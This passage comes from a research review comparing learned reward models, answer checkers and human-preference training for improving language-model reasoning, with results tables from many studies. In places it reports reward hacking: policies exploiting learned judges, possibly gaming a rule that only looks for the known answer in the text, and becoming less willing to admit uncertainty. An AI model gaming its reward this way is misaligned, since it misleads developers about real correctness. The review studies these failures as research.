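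The evidence is also stronger for the 9.9-point gain than for the 2.1-point gain. On 1,319 problems, 2.1 points is about 28 problems, or 1.6 standard errors if the two results were independent. Both systems answered the same problems, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. But Uesato and colleagues also kept whichever of the five rounds had the lowest test error on reward-weighted answers, which favorably biases the 12.7% figure most. The 9.9-point gain on greedy answers is more than five standard errors, far too large to be explained by sampling error or the choice of round.

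Training helped the policy that had only seen five examples in its prompt much more. Its greedy error fell by almost 23 points, to practically the same level as the policy that began with thousands of worked solutions. Here, the final answers to the training problems and the five examples were nearly as good a starting point as written solutions to every problem. Any fine-tuning on the task would presumably produce some of this gain, since a prompted model hasn't yet adapted to the task. Part of the gain in both halves of the table would also have come without a reward model, because imitating solutions that a program had checked lowered the error too, though by less.

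The improvement didn't clearly extend beyond GSM8K. On pre-algebra problems from the MATH dataset, the fine-tuned policy trained against the outcome reward model got 64.6% wrong with majority voting. All the models Uesato and colleagues tested got between 60% and 70% wrong, with no visible pattern by type of supervision.

The fine-tuned policy also used a process reward model's scores to decide when not to answer. When it skipped the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, its error fell from 14.1% on all problems to 2.7% on the ones it answered. Skipping makes the remaining answers more trustworthy, but it doesn't solve any more problems.

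### GRPO with a learned reward

By 2024, fine-tuned models a tenth the size of those Uesato and colleagues used could solve more than 80% of GSM8K, a score that had seemed to require 10¹⁶ parameters. The question was then whether a reward model could still improve a policy that was already good.

*DeepSeekMath* reports one of the clearest gains. Its starting point was a 7B model fine-tuned on 776,000 examples of mathematical problem solving. The researchers trained a reward model from the 7B base model and then ran GRPO on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, all of which came from the fine-tuning data. The policy therefore practised on questions it had seen before. The results are for single answers, without selection:

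| Test set | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (GSM8K problems in Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese school mathematics) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

GSM8K and MATH scores rose by about the same number of points, but this removed 31% of the remaining errors on GSM8K and only 9% on MATH. The researchers left the other fine-tuning questions out of GRPO to see how the policy did on tests without matching training data. On the Chinese tests it improved by 4 to 6 points, so what it learned was not limited to the training questions. This is a better result than Uesato and colleagues got on pre-algebra. However, MGSM-zh is a translation of familiar problems and CMATH also covers school mathematics, so the transfer is mostly from one language to another.

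The trained policy gave correct answers more consistently, but the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts did not increase.

The two studies suggest different answers on whether the reward model needs retraining as the policy changes. In preliminary experiments with the fine-tuned policy, Uesato and colleagues found no significant difference between retraining the reward model each round and leaving it fixed, so they left it fixed. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version in which the reward model trains further on the latest policy's answers, mixed with 10% of its older data. Accuracy rose significantly over two rounds, mostly in the first.

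The second result doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. Each round also replaced the frozen reference model with the current policy, so the KL penalty no longer held the policy near its starting point. The policy also had more training overall. Any of these changes could have helped. Restarting each round from the same weights, as in the earlier study, may also make an old reward model less of a problem.

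### Larger reward models and larger policies

Hou and colleagues trained more than 20 models to study how such gains change with scale. Most of their experiments used a fine-tuned version of GLM4-9B, an openly available model. They used one reward model for all tasks, trained on preference labels for general chat (about 40% of the data) and correctness labels for mathematics and programming (30% each). This makes the study a less pure test than the previous two, because the results don't show how much the preference data contributed.

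The study is cleaner in another respect, because all the policy results are single greedy answers and the reward model doesn't help choose them. The table shows accuracy after PPO for two reward model sizes and for 4 or 16 sampled answers per training prompt.

| Reward model, answers per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 |
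| 9B, 4 answers | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 |
| 9B, 16 answers | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 |
| 32B, 4 answers | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 |
| 32B, 16 answers | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 |

With the 9B reward model and four answers, scores rose by 3.2 points on MATH, 2.3 on GPQA and 3 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but stayed flat on GSM8K. The GPQA gain deserves some caution because the policy started barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

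A larger reward model helped more than extra answers per prompt. With four answers per prompt, increasing the reward model from 9B to 32B parameters added about 2 points on MATH, 2.5 on GPQA and 1.5 on GSM8K. The larger reward model adds computation only during training, since the finished policy still has 9 billion parameters. Increasing the number of answers from 4 to 16 added 1.4 points on MATH with the small reward model and nothing with the large one. Hou and colleagues found the biggest improvement between one answer and four. They increased the batch size along with the number of answers, so each run made the same number of updates, but runs with more answers used more computation.

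However, every PPO run in the table scored slightly below the starting model on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by at most 2 points. On a Chinese test of general chat quality, training against the smaller reward model gave better results, possibly because the larger one fitted noise in the preference labels.

Accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed here, although it rose by more than 5 points from a similar start in *DeepSeekMath*. The choice of algorithm probably doesn't explain the difference, because Hou and colleagues also ran GRPO and got much the same accuracy as with PPO, for example 86.1% on GSM8K with the small reward model and four answers. The training questions are a more likely explanation. *DeepSeekMath* trained only on questions related to GSM8K and MATH, while the later study trained on chat, code and mathematics.

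Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts to train the policy, but accuracy on most reasoning tasks rose early in training and then levelled off, even as the reward kept rising.

The least encouraging result is that larger policies gained less. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench shrank from 4.4 points for the 9B policy to 1.9 for a 200B policy. A 32B reward model may be too weak to help a much stronger policy much, which would fit Song and colleagues' finding that a judge helps less as the model writing the solutions gets stronger. But gains also shrank with policy size when the reward model itself had 200 billion parameters, so a mismatch in size can't fully explain the result. Larger policies also start with higher accuracy, so they have fewer errors left to fix. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models are the cause, but their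 experiments don't separate these explanations.

### The shortfall against best-of-N

Training against the reward model also improved accuracy much less than using it to select answers. Hou and colleagues compared best-of-N selection on the test questions with PPO that sampled N answers to each training prompt. As N increased, average accuracy across MATH, GPQA, LiveCodeBench and GSM8K rose considerably faster with best-of-N than with PPO. They conclude that the policy could learn more from the same reward model.

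The comparison somewhat favors best-of-N, which draws N samples on the test question itself, while the trained policy has to apply what it learned from other questions. The exact calculation for one problem, in which a KL-penalized policy can match best-of-4, assumes that training has reached its optimum on that problem, but the policy isn't trained on the test questions. The shortfall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that PPO optimizes badly, and some of it would probably remain with a perfect optimizer.

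Reward models remain useful after a policy has been trained against them. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained against the outcome reward model got 17.8% of problems wrong by majority vote and 12.7% when the reward model's scores weighted the votes. If training had transferred all of the reward model's information to the policy, weighting the votes should have helped little.

### A learned reward combined with an answer checker

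Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) of Alibaba's Qwen team found the same thing with stronger models in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*. They took 618,000 English and Chinese problems with six sampled answers each, labelled each answer right or wrong by its final result, and trained a reward model to score right answers above wrong ones.

Their GRPO runs did not rely on this model alone. The reward also included the verdict of an answer checker:

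reward = σ(0.5 · r_m) + (r_v − 1)

Here r_m is the reward model's score and r_v is 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. Since σ lies between 0 and 1, every correct answer gets a positive reward and every wrong answer a negative one, so the reward model can only change the order within each group. In the kennel problem, suppose the reward model gives 0 to solution D, which reaches 147 by nonsensical reasoning, and 1 to solution B, which answers 56. On its own, the reward model would favor B, but the formula gives D a reward of 0.50 and B −0.38.

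Yang and colleagues also sampled eight answers to each question and kept only the questions with two to five correct answers, about 66,000 in all, because they thought the policy either couldn't yet learn from the others or no longer needed to. This filtering also ensures that most groups of answers contain both right and wrong ones, which GRPO needs to get a useful signal from the checker.

The finished models were among the best of their time for their size. The 7B version solved 83.6% of MATH problems with a single answer each, compared with 52.4% for the GRPO-trained model from *DeepSeekMath* in the same comparison. That difference doesn't isolate the reward model's effect, because the Qwen models also had a different base model and much more training data. Yang and colleagues give no scores for their fine-tuned models just before GRPO, and even those would show only the combined effect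 of the checker and the reward model.

The results measure selection by the reward model after training. The table shows average accuracy on seven English-language tests when the policies reason in words, without running code.

| Policy | One greedy answer | Majority vote of 8 | Reward model's choice of 8 | Advantage over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 56.9% | 60.6% | 64.5% | 3.9 points |
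| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 62.9% | 66.2% | 68.9% | 2.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 68.2% | 70.2% | 70.8% | 0.6 points |

The reward model still picked better answers than a vote did after it had been used to train all three policies, but its advantage almost disappeared for the largest. The advantage also shrinks with size when the policies can run Python code (6.0, 3.6 and 1.4 points) and in the team's previous generation of models. All three sizes shared one reward model, so this decline parallels the smaller training gains that Hou and colleagues saw with larger policies. On one of the seven tests, a set of science and technology questions, the 72B policy scored nearly 5 points lower with the reward model's choice than with a vote.

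Selecting among multiple answers helped most on hard problems. With Python available and one answer per problem, the 7B policy solved 6 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. A majority vote over 64 answers solved 13, and using the reward model to choose among them solved 21. On problems like these, the most common answer is often wrong, but a reward model can pick out a correct one that appears only a few times.

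### The move to answer checkers

The main line of work soon dropped the learned reward model from this combination. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, learned to solve mathematics and programming problems with GRPO, using a program that verified the solutions instead of a reward model.

Learned judges then returned in a narrower role. *General-Reasoner* (2025) gives the tendency of policies to exploit reward models as one reason to avoid them, but it also points out that programs often fail to recognize a correct answer in an unexpected form. It therefore trains a small language model to decide whether a final answer is equivalent to the known one, and uses the verdict as the GRPO reward. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training with both kinds of verifier and found that a strong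 model-based one matters most when the answers are hard to check. Policies can exploit these judges too. In one run in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the learned verifier's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts after about 200 steps. Because these judges see the known answer, their success is weak evidence about reward models that have to score an answer without it.

The table below lists results for reward models that don't use the known answer. Error rates are converted to the share of problems solved, and gains are in percentage points. Only the rows marked "training" compare the same policy before and after training using the same answering method both times.

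| Study and policy | Source of labels | Use of the reward model | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues, GPT-3 6B | Final-answer check | Selection from 100 | One answer from a fine-tuned 175B model | Slightly above baseline |
| Uesato and colleagues, 70B | Final-answer check | Selection from 96 | GSM8K 77.7% (majority vote) | +7.5 |
| Uesato and colleagues, 70B | Final-answer check | Training, one answer | GSM8K 58.9% | +9.9 |
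| Uesato and colleagues, 70B | Final-answer check | Training, with selection before and after | GSM8K 85.2% | +2.1 |
| *DeepSeekMath*, 7B | Final-answer check | Training, one answer | GSM8K 82.9%, MATH 46.8% | +5.3, +4.9 |
| Hou and colleagues, 9B, with 9B reward model | Correctness and preference labels | Training, one answer | MATH 48.2%, GPQA 27.8%, GSM8K 85.3% | +3.2, +2.3, −0.3 |
| Hou and colleagues, 9B, with 32B reward model | Correctness and preference labels | Training, one answer | MATH 48.2%, GPQA 27.8%, GSM8K 85.3% | +5.3, +4.8, +1.2 |
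| Yang and colleagues, 7B | Final-answer check | Selection from 8, after GRPO with a mixed reward | 66.2% on seven tests (majority vote) | +2.7 |

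## How does a learned reward compare with checking the answer directly?

If every training problem has a known answer and a program can recognize it, the program is usually the better source of rewards. It makes few errors, needs almost no compute and leaves the policy little to exploit. A learned reward is better when correct answers take forms that a program can't recognize. In one small controlled experiment, a learned reward that had no access to the known answers trained a policy about as well as a checker did.

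On problems with known answers, a reward model trained on final-answer labels can at best reproduce the labels a checker would give. The reward model is worth using mainly when there is no known answer to compare with, or when it gives a low score to bad reasoning that reached a right answer.

### DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding reward models

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known account of why a developer chose a checker. They first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model with 671 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it on worked solutions. They sampled 16 answers to each question from the policy and trained it using GRPO, with equally weighted rewards for correctness and format. An answer checker judged correctness, and the required format separated the reasoning from the answer so that a program could find the answer.

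R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Earlier studies gained 2 to 10 points with learned rewards, but the gains aren't directly comparable because R1-Zero was a much larger model, its answers could run to tens of thousands of tokens, and it hadn't had the fine-tuning that the earlier policies started with. The result shows that a checker can be enough on its own, but we can't tell from it how well a learned reward would have done in the same run.

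Guo and colleagues gave two reasons for not using neural reward models, whether outcome or process, on reasoning tasks. They had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy finds ways to score well without answering well. Retraining the reward model also takes a lot of computation and complicates the training pipeline. These reasons are connected because once the policy has learned to exploit a reward model, the developer needs a new one trained on the policy's latest answers, while a rule for comparing numbers does not need retraining.

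*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, gives further reasons why the team gave up on process reward models. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

The main text of *DeepSeek-R1* reports no training run with a learned reward on reasoning tasks, so these reasons are the developers' judgment rather than a measured result. Their judgment carries some weight because the same company had successfully trained against a learned reward in *DeepSeekMath* a year earlier. The team did use learned rewards for general requests, such as writing, where the final DeepSeek-R1 trained against reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against the preference scores risked reward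 hacking.

### Answers that a program can't recognize

A checker needs a known answer in a form it can compare with the model's answer. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in a large collection of Chinese exam questions had a single numerical answer suitable for rule-based checking. Among questions from many university subjects, the share was 45.4%. The other answers may be formulas, lists or sentences, and there are many correct ways to write these.

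In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this causes errors. They assembled 1,000 reasoning questions with known answers, split equally among four types of answer, and paired each question with one correct and one incorrect response from a language model. At least two people checked every label. The table shows the share of responses that different judges classified correctly. The first judge is math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker, and the others are language models that were given the known answer. The last column shows the same models' accuracy without it.

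| Judge | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | All | All, without known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 83.6% | 72.0% | 19.4% | 8.6% | 45.9% | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.2% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 79.6% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.8% | 77.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 94.0% | 99.0% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 78.9% |

The checker's lowest scores exaggerate the problem. Half of the responses are wrong, so a program that rejected everything would score 50%. A score of 8.6% presumably means that when the checker can't parse a response, the benchmark counts that as an error by the checker, whether the response is right or wrong. In training, a response the checker can't parse would normally earn no reward. This does no harm if the response is wrong, but it also denies reward to correct answers in an unexpected form.

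Language models make some of the same mistakes when they check answers. Yan and colleagues found that the models tend to reject a correct but unsimplified expression, or correct values listed in a different order from the known answer. GPT-4o judged 90% of expressions correctly, but only 78% of the equations among them.

The best judge was right on 72.6% of 1,000 harder responses, chosen because five strong models had split three to two over them. Rejecting every response would have scored almost as well, because 70.9% of them were wrong. Yan and colleagues noticed that larger models were more likely to accept wrong answers.

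The last column is most relevant to reward models. Without the known answer, Qwen3-32B's error rate rose from 4% to 21%. Comparing a response's answer with a known one is much easier than working out whether it is right. Models trained specifically as reward models did no better on this benchmark. The Qwen2.5-Math reward model, which was trained on correctness labels, scored the correct response above the incorrect one for 78% of the questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

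Yan and colleagues left proofs out of the benchmark, since a proof has no final answer to compare apart from its reasoning. They suggested that proofs need specialized methods, such as the formal language Lean 4, in which a computer can check every step. This would make exact checking possible again, but only for proofs that a person or the policy itself has written in the formal language.

### Learned verifiers that see the known answer

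Like *General-Reasoner*, Su and colleagues used a language model instead of a rule to compare each answer with the known one. They trained this verifier without human correctness labels. First, they trained a 7B policy on 40,000 questions and had a 72B model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge each sampled answer against the known one. They then trained a 7B verifier on the resulting 160,000 verdicts. Because the answers came from a policy in training, the verifier's training data included the kinds of changing and sometimes badly formatted answers it would later have to judge.

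The verifier receives the question, the last line of the solution and the known answer, and outputs yes or no. Su and colleagues set the reward to either 1 for yes and 0 for no, or the probability that the verifier assigned to yes. They trained new policies, starting from Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 other questions of each kind. The table gives accuracy after training with RLOO, an algorithm that compares the reward for each answer with the average reward for the other answers to the same question.

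| Reward | School mathematics | University subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.4% | 15.0% |
| Rule: the response contains the known answer | 58.5% | 26.3% |
| 72B model's verdict | 61.6% | 28.4% |
| Trained 7B verifier's verdict | 63.0% | 28.1% |
| Trained 7B verifier's probability | 62.9% | 30.0% |

The small verifier did as well as the 72B model that taught it, and both beat the rule. Training the verifier seems to have helped. With a different algorithm, the policy reached 62.5% in mathematics using the trained verifier and 58.8% using an off-the-shelf 7B judge.

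The difference grew with more data. When Su and colleagues increased the number of training questions from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy with the learned verifier rose from 63.4% to 65.0% in mathematics and from 30.8% to 35.0% in the university subjects. With the rule, accuracy in mathematics peaked at 63.1% and then fell to 51.7%, and accuracy in the university subjects fell from 26.2% to 16.9%. A policy could exploit the rule by including the known answer in a response without committing to it. It is unclear whether the policies learned to do this, but the decline shows that a reward with no learned parts isn't necessarily safe.

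However, these results overstate the learned reward's advantage over a good checker. The rule only checked whether the response contained the text of the known answer. In the mathematics test, known answers averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, so few correct solutions would match word for word. A rule would miss far fewer correct solutions on problems with short numerical answers.

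The measurement also favors the verifier. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct produced the verifier's training labels and graded the final test answers, so a policy that learned to exploit that model's grading mistakes would score higher on the test too. Su and colleagues found that this grader agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was above 0.86). This makes large errors unlikely but doesn't rule out mistakes that both models make.

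### One training run, five rewards

A verifier of this kind still needs a known answer to every training problem. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether a reference-free reward could replace the answer key entirely. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a version of GRPO on 5,584 problems from MATH. They changed only the reward between runs, keeping the settings and order of problems the same.

Their judge is a 26B-parameter model that reads a problem and a solution and gives a probability that the final answer is correct, without writing anything. It answers the question twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in opposite orders, and the average of the two probabilities, p, removes any preference for the first or second option. A final adjustment makes the scores behave like real probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct:

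reward = σ(a · log[p/(1 − p)] + b)

Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a and b to 1,024 correctness labels on answers from other language models, then left them fixed. The fitted values, a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, turn a probability of 0.5 into a reward of 0.36 and a probability of 0.9 into a reward of 0.85.

The table shows single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 after 100 training steps. "Same model, untrained" is the judge's base language model before the company's extra training, with the same prompt and the same kind of adjustment.

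| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random, 0 or 1 | 72.8% | +0.65 |
| Same model, untrained as a judge | 75.5% | +3.35 |
| Trained judge | 76.8% | +4.65 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | +4.75 |

The random reward is an important control because random rewards have raised Qwen models' scores in other experiments. Here it barely changed the score, so the gains came from what the judges scored. The policy trained with the trained judge scored 0.1 points lower than the one trained with the answer key, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.75 points lower to 1.5 points higher. Under both rewards, the average solution also grew from 837 tokens to about 1,050, which suggests that the policy learned something similar from each.

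Each reward was used in only one training run, so the confidence intervals cover random variation in the test but not variation between training runs with different random seeds. Testing the same model twice gave results about a point apart. The gain of more than 4 points over no training is probably real, but the 1.3-point difference between the trained and untrained judges could easily be due to chance.

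The reference-free reward also matched the answer key less closely when the policy trained on harder problems. In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. This time, the reference-free reward also gave partial credit for the share of a solution before its first mistake. After 50 steps, MATH-500 accuracy was 74.1% with this reward and 75.3% with the answer key. That difference isn't statistically significant, but the policy trained with the reference-free reward also solved fewer of the training problems, 19.6% compared with 23.0%.

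The judge's errors explain why. On these problems it accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. Because only 17% of the policy's answers were correct, about four in ten of the answers the judge accepted were wrong. Its average reward was 0.73 for a correct answer and 0.41 for a wrong one, a much smaller difference than between the answer key's 1 and 0. The best result, 75.7%, came from combining the answer key with the judge's partial credit for failed attempts, but its lead over the answer key alone was too small to be evidence that the combination is better.

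### How far the result reaches

The experiment provides little evidence about learning from correctness labels. Because a is positive, the adjustment never changes which of two answers scores higher. The 1,024 labels therefore set the scale of the scores, while the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from the underlying language model and its training on general decisions. Most of the gain appeared even with the untrained model. The result is evidence that a reference-free reward can work in training, whatever its source.

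The judge is also about 15 times the size of the policy. It can probably solve many of the problems it judges, so the policy may be learning from a stronger model's knowledge. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that they can't rule this out. MATH is a public dataset, and if the judge's underlying model saw the solutions in its own training, the judge would partly be checking answers against solutions it remembers. Neither source of improvement would help a developer whose policy is already as strong as any available judge.

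Scale is another limit. The main run used 25,600 answers, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero's used about 5.3 million. Agnihotri and Kapoor found no sign of reward hacking, and the judge's average score stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout. But DeepSeek's objection was about large-scale training, and other policies have taken more than 100 steps to start exploiting a judge.

Both authors work for FuturixAI, the company that built the judge. The judge is openly available, and the authors have promised to release their code and data. Others could then repeat the test with several runs and a judge no larger than the policy.

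For mathematics with known answers, the learned reward gave slightly worse results than the answer key and also slowed training. Scoring took 146 seconds of each 340-second training step, on a separate graphics processor. When both questions were asked about every answer to the hard problems, a step took about 13.5 minutes, more than three times the 4 minutes it took with the answer key.

### A process reward in place of the checker

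Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Linking Process to Outcome*, claiming that their reward model trains a policy better than a checker does. The model learns directly from correctness labels, so it is closer to the method in question. For each step t, it estimates h(t), the probability that the step is wrong given that all earlier steps are correct. The probability that the whole solution is correct is then the product of 1 − h(t) over all steps, and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)).

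Suppose a solution has three steps with h equal to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Its chance of being right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. The step rewards are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, which add up to the logarithm of 0.36, so the third step accounts for most of the penalty. No step's reward can exceed zero, so a policy can't raise its total by adding harmless sentences. This may be why the policy didn't start repeating itself, unlike policies trained against two other process reward models.

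Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 57,000 problems with each reward. The results are for single attempts.

| Reward | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 71.6% | 36.3% | 32.5% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 57.5% |
| Answer checker | 76.2% | 38.6% | 38.0% | 30.0% | 16.6% | 62.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues' reward model | 77.8% | 40.0% | 39.3% | 43.3% | 23.3% | 67.5% |
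| Reward model and checker together | 80.4% | 43.0% | 42.1% | 33.3% | 26.6% | 72.5% |

The new reward model beat the checker on all six tests, but its large leads were on the smallest tests. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the reward model scored 43.3% (13 problems) and the checker 30.0% (9 problems). Adding the checker to the reward model lowered the AIME score to 10 problems but raised the scores on the other five tests, which suggests that much of the AIME lead was chance. On MATH-500, the reward model led by 1.6 points, or eight problems. There is stronger evidence that the two rewards work well together, because the combination beat the checker alone on every test, including by 4.2 points on MATH-500.

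The claim to work without "verifiable rewards" applies only to training the policy. The reward model learned from solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, with labels for the final answer and the first wrong step, and producing the final-answer labels required known answers. The method therefore uses known answers to one set of problems to train the policy on another set. The policy trained with the checker had no access to those extra labels, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of step-by-step rewards from that of more data.

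### What developers used in 2026

In the newest laboratory report on this question, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), tasks that are easy to verify still get their rewards from simple rules or test cases. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek no longer trains a separate reward model to output a score. Instead, a generative reward model assesses the policy's work using a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer.

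The policy acts as this judge, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. According to the DeepSeek team, this makes the scoring very robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations, but they give no measurements for either claim in their account of the method. Using one model for both jobs could let the judge improve along with the policy, but the judge would also share the policy's misconceptions and so might not penalize them.

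These rewards train the released model only indirectly. DeepSeek first uses GRPO to train separate specialists, for example in mathematics and programming. The final model then writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that more than ten such specialists assign to each token. This makes it difficult to attribute any part of the final model's performance to a particular reward.

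Agnihotri and Kapoor report that the Kimi models also use generative judges. Kimi K2 (2025) critiques its own answers against rubrics and compares them in pairs. For Kimi K3 (2026), a judge that can work through several steps writes a rubric, then ranks the candidate answers in a tournament of paired comparisons. These comparisons produce preference labels, not correctness labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor add that neither the Kimi reports nor *DeepSeek-V4* gives figures on whether the judges' scores match the actual probability that an answer is correct.

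## Does training on human preferences improve reasoning?

Training on human preferences usually changes reasoning scores by only a few points, up or down. It helps more when the reward model is large and the policy is trained on mathematics questions. One such run raised accuracy on GSM8K by 16 points. Training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions has produced larger gains, although plain DPO on such pairs has also made several models much worse.

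### The early record

Some of the first evidence came from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank answers and used the rankings for RLHF with PPO. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

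However, RLHF lowered scores on several public benchmarks: SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; HellaSwag, which tests common sense; and French-to-English translation. Researchers call it an alignment tax when training a model to behave as people want makes it worse at some tasks. DROP is the closest of the four to a reasoning test because many of its questions require counting or adding up things mentioned in a passage.

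To remedy this, Ouyang and colleagues mixed the PPO updates with updates that make text from the pretraining data more likely. This greatly reduced the performance losses, and the contractors liked the answers as much as before. However, mixing in these updates protects old skills, and the preference data contained little that could teach new reasoning. Almost 46% of the prompts asked for a piece of writing, and the contractors sorted the prompts into ten categories, none of which was mathematics.

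*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reports that the effect depends on model size. The researchers asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful, or the more harmful, of two responses. They used these choices to train models, then measured the models' average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. The training made small models considerably worse. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples of the task, and stayed level when it contained a few.

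This pattern suggests that RLHF mainly taught the large models to recognize what a question was asking for, which examples in the prompt also show them. Bai and colleagues found that models first fine-tuned on code became better at programming after RLHF on ordinary conversation. They offer a similar explanation, that the models presumably followed instructions better.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports no significant difference in accuracy on MMLU's 14,041 questions between DeepMind's chat model Sparrow, which was trained on human preferences, and the same language model with only a prompt telling it how to behave. However, reinforcement learning lowered accuracy from 87% to 65% on questions in a social bias test where the passage doesn't contain the answer and the correct response is to say so. The model became less willing to answer "I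 don't know", which could happen if raters like definite answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. The table shows the six mathematics exams.

| Exam | Questions | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% |
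| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Statistics | 40 | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| AMC 10 | 25 | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| AMC 12 | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |

Even the changes that look large amount to four questions or fewer. Across all six exams, each version answered 142 of the 233 questions correctly.

More recent work on chat preferences also finds small effects. *SPA* (2025) trained models to put harmlessness ahead of other goals, and their accuracy on MMLU rose or fell by about 2 points. MMLU and most of the other tests in these early studies measure knowledge more than multi-step reasoning, so many changes in reasoning would not show up in their scores.

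### How the tax grows during training

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues tracked benchmark scores during training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations and then trained it on the preference data from Bai and colleagues. Their main method was a form of expert iteration guided by a reward model's scores.

Translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse as the reward rose. Common-sense accuracy rose at first and then fell, so a shorter run could have shown a benefit instead of a loss. None of the seven tests covers mathematics, and the model was small. Bai and colleagues also saw the heaviest losses in small models.

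The best remedy tested was to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF. The averaged weights are (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, where θ₀ is the weights before RLHF, θ is the weights after, and α is between 0 and 1. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and lost ability than nearly all the alternatives. Training again on pretraining text, which resembles OpenAI's remedy, did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data.

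### Fourteen sets of preferences

Ivison and colleagues tested reasoning more directly. They started from TÜLU 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and trained it with DPO separately on each of 14 preference datasets. Their reasoning score is the average of the model's scores on GSM8K and Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language tasks. The table shows five of the datasets.

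| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Pairs | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 47.8 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| HH-RLHF (from Bai and colleagues) | Crowdworkers | 158,530 | 46.0 | 65.6 | 45.4 |
| StackExchange | Votes on a question-and-answer site | 500,000 | 46.8 | 67.4 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | Users' votes between two chatbots | 34,269 | 50.4 | 56.7 | 50.7 |
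| PRM800K | Human labels on steps in mathematics solutions | 6,949 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 43.4 |
| UltraFeedback | A language model's ratings of several qualities | 60,908 | 50.9 | 69.3 | 52.8 |

Reasoning scores rose after training on seven of the 14 datasets, fell on six and stayed the same on one. The average change was half a point. Factual knowledge scores stayed within a point of the starting model's. Other abilities changed more. Instruction following improved by up to 8.6 points and truthfulness by up to 12.7.

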